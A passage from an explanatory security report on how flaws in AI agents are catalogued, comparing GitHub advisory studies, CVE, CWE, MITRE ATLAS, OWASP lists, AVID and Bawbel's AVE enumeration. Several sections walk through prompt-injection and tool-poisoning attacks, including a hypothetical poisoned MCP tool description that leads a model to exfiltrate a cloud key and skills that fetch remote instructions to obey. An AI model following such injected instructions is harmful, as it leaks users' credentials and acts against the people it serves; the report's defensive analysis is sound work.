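Cases such as EchoLeak are well known partly because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to the typical flaw in an agent. Published advisories offer a larger sample, and two studies of them found mostly familiar bugs. This suggests that the existing databases may need little change, whereas many new kinds of flaw would have strengthened the case for a separate catalogue. However, it is unclear how much of this result comes from the rules that decide which flaws get an advisory.

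### 295 GitHub advisories

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database for entries published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" or "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages, and read each package's documentation to see what it was for. The main purpose of 84 packages, with 226 advisories, was to run or organise language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools often used in language-model systems, such as the vector database Milvus. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models.

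Each advisory normally lists one or more CWE types. Across all 295, these were the most common:

| Type | What goes wrong | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94 | The program runs an attacker's text as code | 24 |
| CWE-77 | The program puts an attacker's text into a command | 22 |
| CWE-502 | Loading saved data runs code hidden in it | 22 |
| CWE-78 | As CWE-77, for commands to the operating system | 19 |
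| CWE-79 | A web page runs an attacker's script | 19 |
| CWE-22 | A crafted path leads to a file outside the permitted folder | 18 |

The next four types were SQL injection and three kinds of flaw that let an attacker exhaust a program's resources. All ten types existed before agents. Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a new class of code-level weakness specific to language models. The smaller set of MCP flaws from He and colleagues suggests the same.

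This data could hardly have revealed a new class, though. Advisory writers pick the weakness type from CWE's list, so they would give a new kind of flaw the nearest existing type until CWE's maintainers added a better one. CWE-1427, the existing type for prompt injection, was not among the ten most common. The finding is still useful to developers because it shows that most of the bugs that reach GitHub's database are ones they already know how to find and fix.

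To look beyond the code, two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories that affected the first two groups of packages. They used a list of ten risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Before they discussed differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for labels that require this much judgment.

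The most common label was supply chain, which applied to 44 of the 100 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than it should, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. No advisory was labeled as system prompt leakage or misinformation, and 37 had more than one label. From sampling error alone, the true share for prompt injection could be about 12 to 24 percent of the 260.

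The supply chain figure is less informative than it looks, because other developers install every package in the database, so almost any bug in one is a supply chain risk to somebody. Operating system command injection, a very ordinary bug, was the weakness type that most often accompanied this label.

At least 13 of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection were also labelled as excessive agency or improper output handling, which covers software that uses a model's output without checking it. So in most cases, the annotators could identify something that the software around the model should have restricted or checked. CNAs look for the same thing when they decide whether a prompt injection qualifies for a CVE ID, so the pattern may partly reflect which injections qualified.

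### What CWE-94 captures in the spacy-llm advisory

Shifat and colleagues also found that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved in an attack, so the researchers had to sort 133 packages by hand. The existing fields cover the affected package, its versions, the severity and the weakness type.

Shifat and colleagues give the example of an advisory about spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to the text-processing toolkit spaCy. The library inserts each new input into a fixed text called a prompt template. An attacker who could supply the template could include code that the library would run. CWE-94 correctly describes the bug in the library, but according to Shifat and colleagues, it omits that an attacker reaches the bug through prompt templates and model-generated content.

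The finding is sound, but spacy-llm is a poor example of it. The full record from GitHub (2025) also lists CWE-1336, the type for mishandled input to a template engine, and its one-sentence description names the template field, so it does cover the route through the template. The model's role is also doubtful. Both GitHub and SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-25362* call the flaw a server-side template injection, which takes effect when the server fills in the template. The library does this to build the prompt, before any model reads it. An application could make the flaw worse by putting a model's output into the template field, but the attack doesn't need a model to do anything.

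Another advisory in the sample, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, fits the claim better. An attacker's prompt influences the arguments that a model gives to a tool, and the software passes them to a function that executes them. This route would not exist without a model to carry the attacker's text into the tool call.

An advisory from OpenClaw (2026), an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control through chat apps, describes a flaw in a check on changes to the agent's saved configuration. The text explains that "the model/agent is not a trusted principal" and that the check was supposed to separate the model from the human operator, but the weakness field contains only CWE-862, missing authorisation. Someone who reads the whole advisory learns that a manipulated model could rewrite its own settings, but a program that sorts advisories by weakness type would treat the flaw like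 a missing permission check on any website.

### AI flaws in the CVE list

Maugeri's study classified about 128,000 CVE records using an actor-critic system, in which one AI agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system labelled each record as unrelated to AI, AI supply chain (conventional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on), or adversarial AI (attacks on the AI itself). It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

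Only 0.52 percent of the records, or roughly 670, fell into the adversarial category, compared with 1.05 percent in the supply chain category. Some attacks in NIST's taxonomy were underrepresented. Maugeri recommends more detailed CVE records and research that draws on other sources.

The study's abstract gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, which matters because adversarial records are so rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one record in 200 as adversarial, it would produce about 640 false entries, nearly as many as the category's total. It could also have missed real cases whose descriptions were too short to mention a model. The study is good evidence that adversarial records are a small minority, but 0.52 percent is probably much more precise than the method justifies.

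Totals also depend on what counts as AI. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* places 3,127 CVE records, or 51.4 percent of its total, in a category for graphics processors and AI hardware. That implies about 6,100 AI-related records, three times Maugeri's figure. Counting memory bugs in graphics drivers makes AI flaws look more numerous and more conventional, though such bugs can endanger a company that trains models.

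Maugeri found that disclosure of flaws with adversarial implications increased from 2024 onward. As of September 2022, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one CVE entry for a vulnerability in a machine learning model, which involved copying the model in Proofpoint's spam filter to get past it. Academic researchers had been publishing attacks on such models for years, so the single entry was a sign that hardly anyone reported these flaws through the CVE Program, not that models were safe.

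### Flaws that never get an advisory

Like He and colleagues' MCP dataset, both studies cover only flaws that somebody reported and somebody else accepted. GitHub defines a vulnerability as a problem in a project's code and reviews advisories only for packages in a dozen supported ecosystems, such as npm for JavaScript and pip for Python. It also accepts malware, but only from npm. These rules exclude a poisoned document in a company's knowledge base and a malicious skill on ClawHub, so Shifat and colleagues could not have found either with any choice of keywords.

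Suppose researchers have found 1,000 flaws in agents, of which 300 are ordinary bugs in code and 700 are in text or data. If a database admits 80 percent of the bugs and 2 percent of the other flaws, it will contain 240 bugs and 14 other flaws. Ordinary bugs will then make up 94 percent of its entries, although they were only 30 percent of the flaws found.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw advisories, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system affected. Just over half concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's components or the channels through which it receives chat messages. Only 28 (6.0 percent) concerned plugins and skills, and 11 (2.3 percent) concerned the model's context. These low counts do not establish that prompt injection is a minor problem for OpenClaw.

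However, OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports that consist only of prompt injection. The attacker must also get past a boundary such as the sandbox or an authentication check. The policy also excludes reports that show only harmful behaviour by a plugin the user trusted and installed. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* described the same policy on prompt injection in March 2026, while researchers were still filing the 470 advisories. It also reported that the project tells operators to assume that injected content can manipulate the agent. OpenClaw's developers thus consider prompt injection a serious threat but keep most of it out of their advisories. The policy is reasonable for maintainers, who can repair a sandbox but not the model. However, it means that the 2.3 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often prompt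 injection succeeds or how often researchers find it.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 percent mentioned risks specific to AI. If a vendor's policy doesn't mention these risks, a researcher who finds an injection flaw in its product can't easily tell whether the vendor wants to hear about it.

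Reports submitted through a different channel offer a partial check. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) covers 6,427 reports from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software and has specialised in AI projects since 2023. The most common weakness in the AI projects was path traversal, at 11.3 percent, followed by poor access control and denial of service. This suggests that GitHub's reviewers are not the only cause of the familiar pattern. But huntr's bounties are for flaws in code repositories, so its reports would also leave out most poisoned documents and skills.

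Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4 percent of the CVE IDs assigned to AI flaws in their data were missing from the NVD. Anyone who counts AI flaws using only the NVD will miss many that the CVE Program had accepted.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, sorted security issues that developers reported in AI projects into four themes. Two of these, software and external tools, also appear in GitHub's advisories. Issues in the other two, models and data, often lacked a concrete solution, which may be one reason why few of them become advisories.

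Shifat and colleagues' sample also ends in January 2026, before nearly all of that year's growth in advisories. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories from 2026 by 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw was the largest single source, with 629, and almost all OpenClaw advisories appeared after the sample ended.

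None of this shows that the excluded flaws are new or common. GitHub's database also excludes the attacks in *MalSkillBench*, for example, and those were mostly familiar. The two studies support only the narrower claim that the agent flaws now getting through the conventional process are mostly conventional bugs. Both sides of the argument about separate catalogues could have predicted this.

### A new field or a new catalogue

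*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) goes further than Shifat and colleagues by proposing a dedicated database, AIVD. Its example is a membership inference attack, in which someone queries a model to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. It argues that traditional databases overlook such threats, while AIVD would have fields for details such as the model involved. Missing fields alone don't show that a new database is needed, because the owners of an existing one can add fields.

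In fact, existing records already have several places for this information. GCVE's copies of CVE records contain examples:

- **Weakness type:** VulnCheck used CWE-1427 for Context7, which supplies programming documentation to coding agents through an MCP server. An attacker could put instructions into a feature for custom AI instructions, and a connected agent might then send out the user's credentials and delete files. The weakness type alone shows that a model is involved.
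- **Attack pattern:** Amazon's record for the skipped consent question in Strands Agents Tools includes an entry for command injection from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack techniques. A CNA could use the same field for a technique that works through a model.
- **Custom tags:** VulnCheck put its own tag, "x_open-source", on the record for MoviePilot. A CNA could similarly tag records that involve a language model, without waiting for a new version of the format.

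GitHub could also act alone by adding a field for the model's role in a vulnerability. It publishes advisories in a shared format called OSV, and the field could go in the section for data specific to GitHub's database. In the spacy-llm record, that section contains the weakness types and the date of review.

Such a field would have added different amounts of information to three of the advisories mentioned so far:

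| Advisory | Weakness types | The model's part | What a new field would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| spacy-llm's template field | CWE-94, CWE-1336 | None needed | Confirmation that an "LLM" package has an ordinary bug |
| OpenClaw's configuration check | CWE-862 | A manipulated model could change settings it should not control | A fact that is now only in the text |
| Context7's custom instructions | CWE-1427 | The model obeys the attacker's text | Little |

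The field would need a careful definition because a model can be involved in more than one way. In the OpenClaw and Context7 cases, the model helps carry out the attack. In other cases, an ordinary bug causes the damage and the model only receives the result, as when a file-reading tool returns the contents of a private file.

In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) took 52 known flaws in open-source software that agents use, built an agent task to trigger each one, and traced its effects. In 51 cases, the flaw affected security. In 32 of these (62.7 percent), the effect was visible in the text that the model received. In another 15, the effect was present in the tool's output, but the host (the program that runs the agent) removed it or lost it in conversion before the output reached the model. In the other four, the effect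 never appeared in the tool's output.

Those 15 cases make it hard to design a field that records whether an attack's effect reaches the model. The same bug might reach the model in an agent whose host doesn't filter tool output, so the answer depends partly on each user's setup, and a CNA can't give one answer for everybody. It would be better for a shared record to state whether the attack needs a model to act on an attacker's text, since that depends mostly on the flaw and how an attacker exploits it.

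Someone also has to fill in the field. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and more than 700 people registered. Participants ranked the record format among the main areas needing work, and Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should better describe exploit paths. But they also discussed how hard it is to change record formats quickly, and reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program. Many described backlogs caused by the large number of new reports. A busy CNA may well skip an optional field, and a blank could then mean either that no model was involved or that nobody checked. An explicit "unknown" value would help, as would limiting the field to a single question.

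A new catalogue could require the field from the start, but its operators would have to repeat much of what existing CVE records contain and persuade defenders to check one more source. For a flaw like OpenClaw's, which already has a public advisory with a named product and a fix, adding a field takes less work and is more likely to reach the people who need the information.

Adding fields to GitHub's database would not help with math-calculator, the skill that gives an attacker control of the user's machine, because the database has no record for it. To include it, GitHub would have to change what it accepts, as it has already done for malicious packages on npm.

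## Lists of flaws, weakness types, attacks and malicious packages

Security teams publish lists of individual flaws, weakness types, attack techniques and malicious packages, and call them all "enumerations". A CNA's refusal to assign a CVE ID to a harmful skill therefore doesn't prove the need for a new catalogue, because the skill may belong on an existing list of another kind.

### One stolen key in four lists

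Suppose a developer has installed an MCP server called notes-search from npm. An attacker takes over the maintainer's account and publishes version 1.4, in which the search tool has a new description. The description contains an instruction to read the developer's cloud key from a file and include it in every search. The developer's client loads the new text without asking for approval, the model follows the instruction, and the server sends the key to the attacker.

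| Kind of list | Question a reader can answer with it | Likely entry for this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws (CVE) | Which product is vulnerable, and which version fixes it? | The client, for not asking; possibly also notes-search 1.4, since an attacker altered an honest product |
| Weakness types (CWE) | What kind of mistake made this possible? | CWE-356, missing user interaction for a potentially unsafe action, for the client; CWE-506, embedded malicious code, for the server |
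| Attack techniques (ATLAS) | What did the attacker do? | AI Agent Tool Poisoning, then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Malicious packages (OSV) | Which copy do I have to remove? | notes-search 1.4 on npm |

OSV includes a list of malicious packages that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains in a public repository. Each entry has an identifier beginning with "MAL" and gives the package's registry, name and affected versions. Entries come from researchers and automated feeds.

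The attack on notes-search would add entries only to the CVE and OSV lists. The weakness types and techniques it involved were already listed, and more attacks like it would not add new ones. A CVE ID or MAL identifier refers to something an administrator can look for on a laptop.

If the attacker had written notes-search from scratch, a CNA could not assign the server a CVE ID, but the OSV entry would be much the same. If the attacker had instead offered notes-search as a remote server, OSV would have no package to list. The client could still get a CVE ID, but none of the four lists would identify the poisoned text.

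### Four AI weaknesses out of 956

CWE is maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses. MITRE considers four of them specific to AI:

- **CWE-1039:** A product that recognises images, sounds or other complex inputs doesn't properly handle ones that someone has altered to fool it.
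- **CWE-1426:** A product doesn't adequately check what a generative model produces.
- **CWE-1427:** A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions.
- **CWE-1434:** A product runs a generative model with settings that make errors unacceptably common.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a reading list for developers that first appeared in April 2026, combines these four with 13 general weaknesses. The 13 include the six types that Shifat and colleagues found most often in GitHub's advisories. They also include CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges, which MITRE also calls "excessive agency", the name of one of OWASP's risks for language models. MITRE added 16 weaknesses to CWE in version 5.0, but its list of changes shows that the AI-specific group stayed the same.

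CWE-1427 looks like the obvious type for the notes-search attack, but GCVE's copy of the entry includes notes that suggest another type for third-party content without naming one. CNAs may therefore file reports of poisoned tool descriptions under several types.

An example in the CWE-1427 entry in version 4.19.1 shows what the type was designed for. A program asks the user for two CWE numbers and has a chatbot explain the difference. An attacker enters a number followed by an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The developer can fix this by rejecting anything that isn't a CWE number. This kind of check wouldn't work for a tool description, which has to be free text.

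MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. A CWE entry has to describe a developer's mistake, and "tool poisoning" is the name of an attack. In the notes-search attack, the mistake was building a client that didn't ask for approval. CWE already has a general type for that mistake, so it may not need an entry for tool poisoning.

Cisco argues that AI weaknesses are harder to identify and manage because AI systems generally don't separate control from data. MITRE thinks this matters less for CWE, which describes weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from code, configuration or data. CWE can therefore accommodate AI weaknesses more easily than the CVE rules can under NVIDIA's reading. In version 5.0, MITRE also added AI-specific development stages, so the CWE-1427 entry can now record that a developer may introduce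 the weakness during training.

MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* says that people who work with CWE and CVE set up an AI Working Group to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage. According to Cisco, the group reviews proposals submitted through a GitHub repository. The process can be slow. One contributor proposed an entry on prompt injection in March 2023, and another did in August. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the main draft in June 2024, and MITRE published the entry as CWE-1427 that November, 20 months after the first proposal.

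### OWASP's two top tens

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are broad risks. In its announcement, OWASP cites hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data as an example of ASI01, agent goal hijack. The notes-search attack would also fit ASI01. ASI10, rogue agents, includes agents that exceed their limits without an attacker, so it extends well beyond what a CNA would call a vulnerability.

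In November 2026, OWASP still described its MCP Top 10 as a beta version, the third of five planned phases, although the list's labels include the year 2025. OWASP publishes drafts in a public repository and revises them after comments and pilot testing.

The notes-search attack could go under MCP03 (tool poisoning), MCP04 (supply chain attacks), MCP06 (prompt injection) or, since it exposed a key, MCP01 (secret exposure). This overlap is harmless in a checklist but makes the list unsuitable for counting attacks. Two other entries, on missing logs and on servers that staff set up without permission, mostly concern how an organisation runs its systems, so no supplier could fix them with a patch.

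OWASP's labels are also poor permanent identifiers, because each number is only a risk's position in one edition of the list. Excessive agency, for example, was LLM08 in an earlier list for language model applications and became LLM06 in the 2025 edition. A database that stores these labels also has to store the edition.

### ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a list of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with defenses and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 that focused on agents.

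ATLAS has grown since then. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that involved 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project began in 2024, so some of these may already be in the 2025 total. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has made it easier for outsiders to propose entries. Users can filter techniques by maturity to help separate emerging threats from established ones.

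ATLAS has separate entries for different stages of an attack with a poisoned tool:

- **Preparation:** In MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104), an attacker creates a harmful tool and offers it through a site such as GitHub or npm, or as a remote server.
- **Entry:** MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0010.005) covers tools as a way into the victim's supply chain. MITRE cites a real case in which a poisoned MCP server took users' private data.
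- **Execution:** In MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0011.002), the victim's agent calls the tool.
- **Persistence:** In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110), an attacker alters a harmless tool that the agent already uses, and so keeps influencing the agent over time.

The hijacked notes-search falls under AML.T0110, while a version that was malicious from the start would fall under AML.T0104. ATLAS makes much the same distinction as the CVE rules, but it covers both cases.

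This level of detail helps defenders plan. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.

ATLAS is much less useful for finding a particular poisoned tool. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defenses, reproduces ATLAS's technique definitions and has a place to link each one to digital artefacts that defenders can examine, such as files, but it lists none yet for AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

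### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. It is different from the AIVD that *Establishing Minimum Elements* proposed. AVID is broader than the CVE list because it covers ethical and performance failures as well as security. For example, a model that gives worse answers about one ethnic group could have an entry, even though no attacker is involved.

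AVID contains reports and vulnerabilities. A report documents one observed failure, usually in a named model or system, while a vulnerability describes a more general failure that one or more reports may support. AVID numbers the two separately, so a single total would mean little. The public can submit reports, which editors review.

An AVID report on notes-search could describe how a certain model followed the instructions in the poisoned description, which would help people choosing a model. It would be less useful to someone who needs to remove version 1.4, because AVID is organised around failures of AI systems, not installed packages.

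### Bitwarden and Shai-Hulud

CVE is a list of flaws, and it covers deliberately malicious npm packages inconsistently. The hijacked version of Bitwarden's command-line tool received a CVE ID in 2026, but most of the packages infected by Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, did not.

Shai-Hulud searched developers' machines for credentials. When it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. It compromised more than 500 packages. Like Bitwarden's tool, these were legitimate products that someone had altered, so rule 4.1.8 allowed but did not require CVE IDs for them.

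It is unclear how many CVE IDs the worm would have needed. Under rule 4.2.13, products that share vulnerable code get a single ID, so one record could list all 500 packages if the worm counts as the shared code. If each hijacked release counts as a separate compromise, there should be about 500 records. The CVE Program wrote the rule for flaws that suppliers introduce by mistake, and it gives little guidance on code that copies itself into other people's products.

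A CVE ID can also come too late to prevent harm. Bitwarden's came long after the malicious release was no longer available, so it could only help people discover that they had installed that release. In spring 2026, there was another npm-style attack, which borrowed Shai-Hulud's name. Within 42 minutes of detecting an infected package, defenders were telling its users which older version to use.

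As with malicious skills, upgrading is not enough. Users also have to replace stolen credentials, and the 2026 attackers could leave harmful files outside any package. Developers had to check their repositories for new editor tasks and altered settings for AI tools, which a package scanner might not examine.

The uneven coverage is probably worse for defenders than no coverage would be. If CNAs never assigned IDs to malicious releases, they would know to look elsewhere. But an administrator who finds the Bitwarden record may assume that other hijacked packages have records too, and that a package without one is safe.

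The malicious-package list handles these cases better because it accepts packages regardless of their history and doesn't depend on a supplier producing a fix. On npm, nobody can reuse a version number, so a package name and version always refer to the same files, and a scanner can easily match the list's entries.

### Which identifiers are still missing

Attack classes already have identifiers, and ATLAS's are the most suitable for long-term use. The main problem is that organisations define the classes differently. In CrowdStrike's *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026), an attacker publishes a tool with hidden instructions in its description. MITRE's similarly named technique covers only harmless tools that an attacker later alters, and OWASP's version also includes tampering with a tool's output. Two scanners could therefore both report "tool poisoning" for different attacks.

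A published mapping between these definitions would solve much of that problem without new numbers. A new list of attack classes, such as AVE, would have to offer more, for example narrower classes or instructions for detecting them in a component.

The larger gap is in identifying individual harmful components that don't come from a package registry. Math-calculator, the malicious skill described earlier, needs an identifier so that people know which skill to delete. ATLAS only provides a way to classify the attack, and the CVE rules exclude the skill. The malicious-package list would be the natural place for it, but that list is organised by package registry, and many users copy skills from a website or a GitHub folder.

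Extending that list to skills may be easier than building a new one. An entry could use ClawHub's version number or, for a skill on GitHub, the commit that contains the harmful text. This would not catch a reworded copy or work for a remote MCP server.

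## How the Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration works

The Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) is the most developed attempt to catalogue flaws in agent components. It lists classes of attack, and each record is supposed to explain how to find that attack in a file. Its publisher, Bawbel, also makes an open-source scanner that reports findings under AVE numbers.

Bawbel's *AVE Specification* lists seven types of component: skills, MCP servers, system prompts, plugins, knowledge bases, fine-tuned models and the protocols agents use to talk to each other. Its scope is confusing for models because it includes backdoors in fine-tuned models, which are flaws in the weights, but excludes flaws in model weights. Bawbel excludes these on the grounds that they get CVE IDs, but CNAs haven't settled whether models can have CVE IDs.

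AVE grew from 40 records on 27 April 2026 to 45 on 5 May, according to Chak (2026) in *Bawbel Scanner v1.1.0*. By June it had 48, all listed in Bawbel's *AVE*, and Bawbel doesn't seem to have announced any since. The five records from May cover newer features of MCP, such as the "server card" that an agent reads to discover a server's tools. The last three cover hijacked tool hooks, hard-coded credentials and unsafe delegation between agents.

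Anyone can propose a record, but the attack must have occurred in the real world or have a working proof of concept. This rule should exclude attacks that someone has only imagined, but Bawbel's documentation doesn't apply it consistently. The scoring scheme includes a lower multiplier for "theoretical" attacks, and the instructions to contributors make that multiplier the default. The specification requires at least one reference in every record, but the instructions don't list references as a required field. Without a reference, an outsider can't check that the attack happened.

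### AVE-2026-00001, field by field

The first record concerns skills that fetch their instructions from the internet. Chak's *Skill files are the new supply chain attack surface* gives a simplified example called Data Analysis Assistant. The skill tells the agent to fetch its operating instructions from a web address before answering any question, and to follow them exactly. At first the address returns harmless text. Three weeks later the attacker changes that text, and every agent with the skill follows the new version. Comparing the skill file with an approved copy doesn't reveal the change, because the file itself is the same. The ClawSwarm skills, which take tasks from a remote server, carry a similar risk.

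*Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* includes a sample of this record with scores but mostly placeholder text. In the table below, the platforms, mappings, score and status come from Bawbel's samples. The other entries are values that would suit Chak's example.

| Field | What Bawbel asks for | AVE-2026-00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Component type | One of the seven types | Skill |
| Attack class and description | A category, then a full technical account | The agent loads instructions from an address that an attacker can change |
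| Platforms and registries | At least one of each | Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf; ClawHub and Smithery |
| Behavioural fingerprint | One sentence that characterises the attack | A skill tells the agent to fetch outside instructions and obey them |
| Behavioural vector | Tags for the capabilities involved | Fetching outside content |
| Detection method | Step-by-step instructions | Search for phrases such as "fetch your instructions from", then check who controls the address |
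| Indicators of compromise | At least two signs to look for | The address, and an order to follow whatever it returns |
| Remediation | Step-by-step instructions | Delete the order, or copy the reviewed instructions into the skill |
| Mappings | OWASP's two top tens, NIST's AI risk framework and ATLAS | ASI01, MCP01 and MCP03, among others |
| Severity | An AIVSS score, with reasons | 8.0 (high) |
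| Status | Active, mitigated, disputed or deprecated | Active |

The behavioural fingerprint is an English sentence, so it can describe a reworded copy of a skill that a fingerprint computed from a file would miss. But two people may disagree about whether a skill fits the sentence.

Some of the other fields are less clear. The specification defines the behavioural vector as a set of tags, which the scanner can use to spot dangerous combinations. In *Why we built AVE*, Chak describes it as concrete examples of the attack, so contributors could fill in the same field with different kinds of information. Another required field records whether "kill-switch coordination" is in progress, but the specification doesn't explain who would switch off what.

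Bawbel's OWASP mappings for the attack also vary. Its sample lists MCP01 (secret exposure) and MCP03 (tool poisoning), while its scanner's documentation lists MCP03 and MCP04 (supply chain attacks). MCP04 fits better than MCP01 because nothing in Chak's example exposes a secret. The difference matters to a company that groups its alerts by OWASP category, since the same finding could end up in different groups.

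### What an AVE number identifies

Bawbel describes AVE as the "same idea as CVE and CWE, applied to agents". AVE is much closer to CWE than to CVE, because one record covers every variant of an attack and its number doesn't identify a particular component. It is closer still to ATLAS, because most titles name something an attacker does.

The table matches some earlier cases to AVE records by title.

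| Case | Closest AVE records | What a defender still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Math-calculator, the skill that opens a reverse shell | Possibly 00004, arbitrary code execution | Which skill to delete |
| The careless setup script that downloads and runs another script | 00004 again | Whether the author has published a fix |
| The hijacked notes-search server | 00002, tool poisoning; 00003, credential theft | Which version to remove |
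| EchoLeak | 00016, injection through retrieval; 00040, insecure output handling | Whether Microsoft has fixed Copilot |
| Derp, the skill that adds bugs to code | Possibly 00007, goal hijacking | Which skill to delete and what code it changed |

Math-calculator and the setup script might share an AVE number even though one author is an attacker and the other made a mistake. AVE has no field for intent, so a defender can't tell from the number whether to wait for a corrected version or start replacing stolen passwords. A scanner could supply the missing details by reporting the AVE number with the component's name and version, but other people would need a shared record of that finding.

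An AVE number establishes little about a component. In Bawbel's own scan of 100 popular MCP servers, the scanner reported AVE-2026-00002, tool poisoning, for Context7 because a tool description contained the words "IMPORTANT: Do not". Chak acknowledges that some findings of this type are probably overzealous documentation. The CVE record for Context7, by contrast, describes a specific feature that an attacker could exploit.

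The disclosure policy seems designed for a catalogue of individual flaws. Bawbel gives a component's publisher 90 days' notice before releasing a record, or 14 days if the attack scores 9.0 or more, but an attack class usually has no single publisher to notify. The policy makes no exception for malicious publishers, so if the example is a malicious skill, the notice goes to the attacker. Bawbel notifies the registry at the same time, so the registry could remove the skill at once.

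### Bawbel's three reasons for AVE

Chak argues that agent security lacked stable names for attacks, a suitable severity score and records designed for detection. The argument about names is the most convincing. Chak points out that researchers use "tool poisoning" and "tool description injection" for the same attack, and CrowdStrike, MITRE and OWASP also use "tool poisoning" for different attacks, as the previous comparison showed.

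AVE-2026-00001 shows why numbers help, because it has kept the same number under three titles. Bawbel has called it "external instruction fetch" and "metamorphic payload via external config fetch", and the scanner's first release notes, which chaksaray posted as *v0.1.0*, use a third title. AVE also has separate records for a poisoned tool description and a manipulated tool result, a useful distinction that OWASP's MCP list does not make.

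MITRE added agent-focused techniques to ATLAS in 2025, each with a public identifier, so AVE was not the first list of its kind. Chak nevertheless claimed in April 2026, in *We Built the CVE Database for AI Agents*, that nobody else had published a systematic enumeration, apart from a proprietary classification at Cisco. Bawbel's own schema has a field for the ATLAS techniques, but the mapping would be more useful if it stated whether each AVE class is wider than, narrower than or equivalent to the ATLAS technique. Chak's post on version 1.1.0 of the scanner also gets some of OWASP's names wrong, labelling ASI01 "Prompt Injection" and ASI08 "Goal Hijacking" when OWASP's entry for goal hijacking is ASI01.

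The second reason is that CVSS, according to Chak, can't measure how much an agent's powers add to the danger. The same prompt injection might score 4.0 in a chatbot with no tools or memory, and 8.5 in an agent with both. AIVSS addresses this by combining a CVSS score with factors that describe the agent. But AVE gives each attack class a single score, based on one set of assumptions about the agent. AVE-2026-00007, goal hijacking through prompt injection, scores 6.1. The scanner takes the scores for its findings from AVE's records, so it would give this attack 6.1 in both Chak's chatbot and Chak's agent. Someone would have to score each agent separately to show the difference, which doesn't require a new catalogue.

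The third reason depends partly on mistakes about CVE. Chak writes that CVE records describe vulnerabilities "after they are exploited", but the CVE Program doesn't require exploitation, and CISA knew of none when it assessed the MCP Inspector's flaw.

Chak also uses that flaw, CVE-2025-49596, as one of three examples when complaining that CVE IDs don't indicate the attack class or the remedy. But CNA rule 5.1.7 requires every record to include the vulnerability's type or cause, and GitHub's record included both a type and a remedy. Chak could fairly reply that a weakness type describes the developer's mistake, not the attacker's technique. CNAs can add an attack pattern, as Amazon did for Strands Agents Tools, but they don't have to.

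Chak also objects that these records don't explain how to detect the flaw in a skill file, and here Chak has a point. A version number is enough for the Inspector, but it is much less useful for a harmful instruction that anyone can reword and republish. A description of the attack, some examples and a list of signs would help a scanner developer more than the name of one bad skill.

Even good detection instructions may identify a risky design without confirming an attack. In reply to a comment, Chak says static analysis "fundamentally cannot solve" the attack in AVE-2026-00001, because the harmful text is on a remote server and can change after the scan. A scanner can only find the line that tells the agent to fetch instructions. An honest company might use the same line to fetch instructions from its own server, and Bawbel gives this as an example of a finding that a reviewer may legitimately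 suppress.

### Overlapping records

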